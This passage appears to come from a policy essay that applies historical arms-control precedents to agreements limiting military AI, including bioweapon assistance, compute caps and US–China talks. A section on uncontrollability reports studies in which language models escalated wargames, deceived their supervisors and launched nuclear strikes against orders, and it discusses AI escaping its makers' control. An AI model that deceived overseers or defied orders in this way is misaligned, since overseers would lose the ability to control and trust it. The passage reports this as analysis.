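AI could help someone choose a dangerous organism, grow it or turn it into a weapon. Nixon's advisers objected in 1969 mainly that biological weapons work slowly and add little to a nuclear arsenal, and AI help would not change that for the great powers. The United States, Russia and China have also promised never to make such weapons. They would therefore give up little that they admit to wanting if they agreed to ban this kind of AI help.

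Nuclear powers would also gain from restricting AI help with biological weapons, because a cheap route to mass killing helps a poor state or a terrorist group far more than it helps them. Matthew Meselson made this argument against the American anthrax programme. Some companies already restrict this kind of help. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons.

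Governments could turn such practices into a common rule for companies, requiring tests before release and limiting publication of the files that make up a capable model. The limits matter because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. This capability looks like the easiest of the four to restrict, but the rule would restrain outsiders better than the governments that made it. A state could run an unrestricted model in a military laboratory and call the work vaccine research. The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for years.

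### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design and test their successors. Although it destroys nothing by itself, it has military value because it speeds up the development of every other capability. The benefit depends heavily on who starts first.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of China's. If automation tripled the pace of research and the United States automated first, American developers would make 21 months of progress, at the old pace, in the seven months before China reached the same point. China would still be seven months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability would have tripled. China would then have more reason than the United States to want a ban, as in the earlier example of an unequal pair.

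A short lead also gives the leader more reason to accept a ban. In the example based on the American atomic monopoly, the leader gained from a ban only if its planners looked more than four times as far ahead as they expected the monopoly to last. For the atomic bomb, they had to look at least sixteen years ahead, but with a seven-month lead they would have to look only 28 months ahead. An American government that expects China to keep catching up should therefore find an agreement easier to accept than Truman's did. If it expects automation to make the lead permanent, it has little reason to accept one.

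Monitoring would be difficult in either case. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone notices when a weapons programme succeeds, as they would after a nuclear test. But a company that has automated its research can keep quiet about it, and automated research runs on the same chips as ordinary development. A ban on automated research alone is therefore among the least promising options, although a limit on large data centres would slow some of that research.

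### The argument from uncontrollability

A weapon is valuable only if it does what its owner wants. Many advocates of a halt argue that developers do not know how to control systems much more capable than people, which might pursue aims nobody chose. If they are right, such a system has negative military value because it would endanger the state that built it along with everyone else, and a government that gave it up would lose nothing in war. This is the strongest case for a halt because it holds even if states refuse to give up useful weapons.

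The precedent for halting a prized AI capability would be a weapon that endangers its user. Nixon publicly made this case about biological weapons, warning that they might cause global epidemics. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would rate the danger from AI about as highly as governments in the 1960s rated nuclear war. He cites a 2023 statement in which leading AI figures from the United States and China compared the two risks.

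There is some evidence that models behave dangerously in military settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models lead imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In similar tests of twelve newer models, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders. Models with better reasoning were no safer. These were older models playing a game, so the results show that they were unreliable but are weak evidence about whether a future system could escape human control. An army could also keep such models away from the launch controls and use them for something else.

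Critics reply that states will disagree about the danger before the system exists, and that the leader may expect to control it. A variant of the two-state example shows why this disagreement matters. It uses the cancelling weapon, with *a* and *h* at 4 and *c* at 1, and assumes that each state would lose 100 for every system that escapes control, whoever built it. A state that puts the chance of escape at 1 percent for each system counts a further loss of 1 for every system that either side builds. The results in the table are based on each state's own estimate of that chance.

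| First state's estimate | Second state's estimate | What happens without a ban | Effect of a ban both keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Both build, and each gets −1 | Each gains 1 |
| 1% | 1% | Both build, and each gets −3 | Each gains 3 |
| 5% | 5% | Neither builds, and each gets 0 | No change |
| 5% | 1% | Only the second builds; the first gets −9, the second 2 | The first gains 9, the second loses 2 |

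Building raises a state's payoff by 3, before counting the danger, so a state will stop on its own once it puts the risk above 3 percent. A treaty helps most when both states see a real danger but think it small enough to accept, because they would keep building without a treaty and would both be much better off with one.

In the last row, the frightened state would stop regardless of what its rival did, so the confident state would gain nothing from a ban that made it stop too. To get its rival to stop, the frightened state could offer a concession worth between 2 and 9, such as access to trade, or it could make a threat. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This might produce restraint without a treaty,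 but a state must find its rival's project before it can sabotage it, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that both want to avoid.

Past governments usually tried to make a dangerous weapon safer for themselves before they considered giving it up. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of Britain's chlorine back over its own soldiers, and armies turned to gas shells, which burst at a distance from the troops firing them. Soviet planners assigned smallpox and plague to targets on other continents. A government with the leading AI companies on its soil would probably also expect its engineers to make the technology safer. A serious accident might change its mind, if the accident was bad enough to overcome that confidence but still left time for talks.

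### Proposals to cap computing power

Halt proposals differ in what they would have inspectors count. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways of verifying limits on military AI:

- Inspectors could examine software, though its owner could change it as soon as they left.
- States could restrict what outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run.
- States could agree on how machines behave, such as how far an unmanned warship keeps from other ships.
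- States could restrict the chips and data centres that AI needs.

Scher and colleagues (2025) take the last approach. Finke describes their proposal as a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. A numerical limit avoids the problem that nobody can define "AI" precisely enough to ban it. The delegates at St Petersburg solved a similar problem in 1868 by drawing an arbitrary line at 400 grams.

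As Finke points out, such a cap would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their methods and training data. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run at the limit could produce a system that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. The superpowers had the same problem after they capped missile launchers in 1972 and then put more warheads on each missile. To hold AI at a fixed level, states would have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut could lead them to renegotiate the whole agreement.

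Finke studies how a cap should loosen or end. None of the earlier treaties he surveys, including the Washington naval treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, specified what achievement would end it. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. A halt also needs a condition for ending, because most of its supporters want AI development to resume once it is safe.

A fixed expiry date for the cap would be easy to verify, but companies could use the wait to prepare for a race. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent the loss of sovereignty. Finke recommends combining the two by keeping the cap in place for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for relaxing it.

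The balloon ban of 1899 suggests a weakness in Finke's plan. Most of the great powers refused to renew the ban once they thought they knew who would gain from air power, and an AI agreement that left its hardest terms for later could lose support in the same way. Finke's plan at least keeps the cap in place while the organisation works, whereas the balloon ban lapsed automatically.

Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members could react if an outsider began to catch up. But a member that already owned large data centres could start a forbidden training run the day it left, or earlier if it cheated. Parties to the Washington treaty had to give two years' notice, and their rivals then had years more to respond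 while the departing state built new battleships.

Some researchers hope to prevent a breakout with hardware that needs permission from several countries to run. Each party would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could withhold it to stop their work. Finke does not count on such a system and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation helped persuade Britain to give up the dum-dum bullet, for which substitutes were arriving, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking the biological weapons treaty.

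### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese presidents have discussed the risks of AI since 2023. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

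In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

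A promise to keep humans involved restricts a country very little, because it can still develop any system it likes as long as someone approves the decisions. Scharre and Lamberth also observe that a rival probably could not see what part AI plays in controlling nuclear weapons. The chip restrictions are better evidence of American priorities. They suggest that Washington still wants to widen its lead, which makes equal limits unattractive to it.

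Talks can still matter before they produce an agreement. In 1967 Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument that missile defences were dangerous, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them. By then, however, the two sides had roughly equal nuclear forces and could count each other's launchers by satellite.

### The OpenAI proposal

AI companies have made more specific suggestions. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called for these limits in November 2026. The shared measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much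 smarter than people AI can get*.

The plan resembles a series of rising caps, and caps are the limit that rivals have most often accepted on weapons they prize. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the plan would need few signatures. But developers could shift to competing on whatever the agreement does not measure, as navies shifted to cruisers after the Washington treaty capped battleships. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a developer could train a model to do better at long tasks without improving its score.

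Companies also cannot bind governments. Altman and Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, which they see as vital to national security. If every leading company slowed down, a government that wanted a military lead could order one to continue or start its own project.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

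Talks on autonomous weapons come closest to a direct test, because states have discussed limits on them for more than ten years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Before their conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supportive states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, including some that were merely open to the idea.

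The proposal failed on 21 November. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. The conference told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

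The consensus rule alone cannot explain the failure, because states reached agreement on blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule. Armies had little use for those lasers, but they expect a good deal from drones that can find and attack targets without a radio link that the enemy could jam. As Rosert and Sauer warned, these weapons are also harder to define, so military value may not be the only cause. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have used such drones in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale. If so, the period in which states can give them up with little military loss may be ending.

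Supporters could leave the consensus talks and write their own treaty, as Canada did with landmines. Many states would probably join, but probably not Russia or the United States. A narrower rule might attract them. Scharre and Lamberth think that advance bans work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do than when they rely on technical details that may change. A ban on machines designed to hunt people, with an exception for machines that shoot down missiles, would follow this advice.

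### Which agreements look more and less likely

The table below applies the record to the main forms of agreement. It covers the next several years and assumes relations between Washington and Beijing stay roughly as they are.

| Form of agreement | Closest precedents | Prospect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General promises of human control | Pledges that leave existing forces alone | Likely, with little effect | High |
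| Shared restrictions on AI help with biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fairly likely against outsiders, weaker between the parties | Moderate |
| Binding limits on some autonomous weapons | Landmines, blinding lasers | Likely among many states, unlikely to include Russia and the United States | Moderate |
| A cap on the largest training runs | Washington naval treaty, SALT I | Unlikely now, possible if both powers see the same danger and can check on each other | Low |
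| A ban on offensive cyber tools or all military AI | Failed attempts to abolish bombers | Very unlikely | High |

The forecast for a training cap deserves low confidence for three reasons. Rivals have capped weapons they prized when neither side could expect to win the race, and American and Chinese leaders may come to see AI the same way. The sample of past cases also leaves out agreements that nobody attempted. Most importantly, the forecast depends on whether the two governments believe they can control more capable systems, and that belief could change quickly. If both came to think that such a system would probably escape its makers, a cap would take nothing useful from either, and prized weapons would no longer be the right comparison.

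AI differs from every earlier case in who builds it and what an agreement would have to control. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. A government may therefore have to restrain firms that know more about the technology than its officials do. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Nuclear arsenals developed over decades, while the British institute's hardest hacking test went from unsolved to routine within one generation of models.

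A state can delete an AI model and still keep a hidden copy, which it can't do with a missile. A spy can also steal a model and leave the original in place. Inspectors of nuclear missiles could measure radiation and compare it with an agreed standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable test that all experts would accept, so inspectors could count chips more reliably than they could judge what a system can do.

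None of the nine cases involved a weapon that might act against its owner on its own. Gas could drift and disease could spread, but neither could deceive the people in charge of it. States have never renounced a weapon in advance because they feared losing control of it. Governments that agreed to halt AI for that reason would be acting on a forecast they could not safely test.
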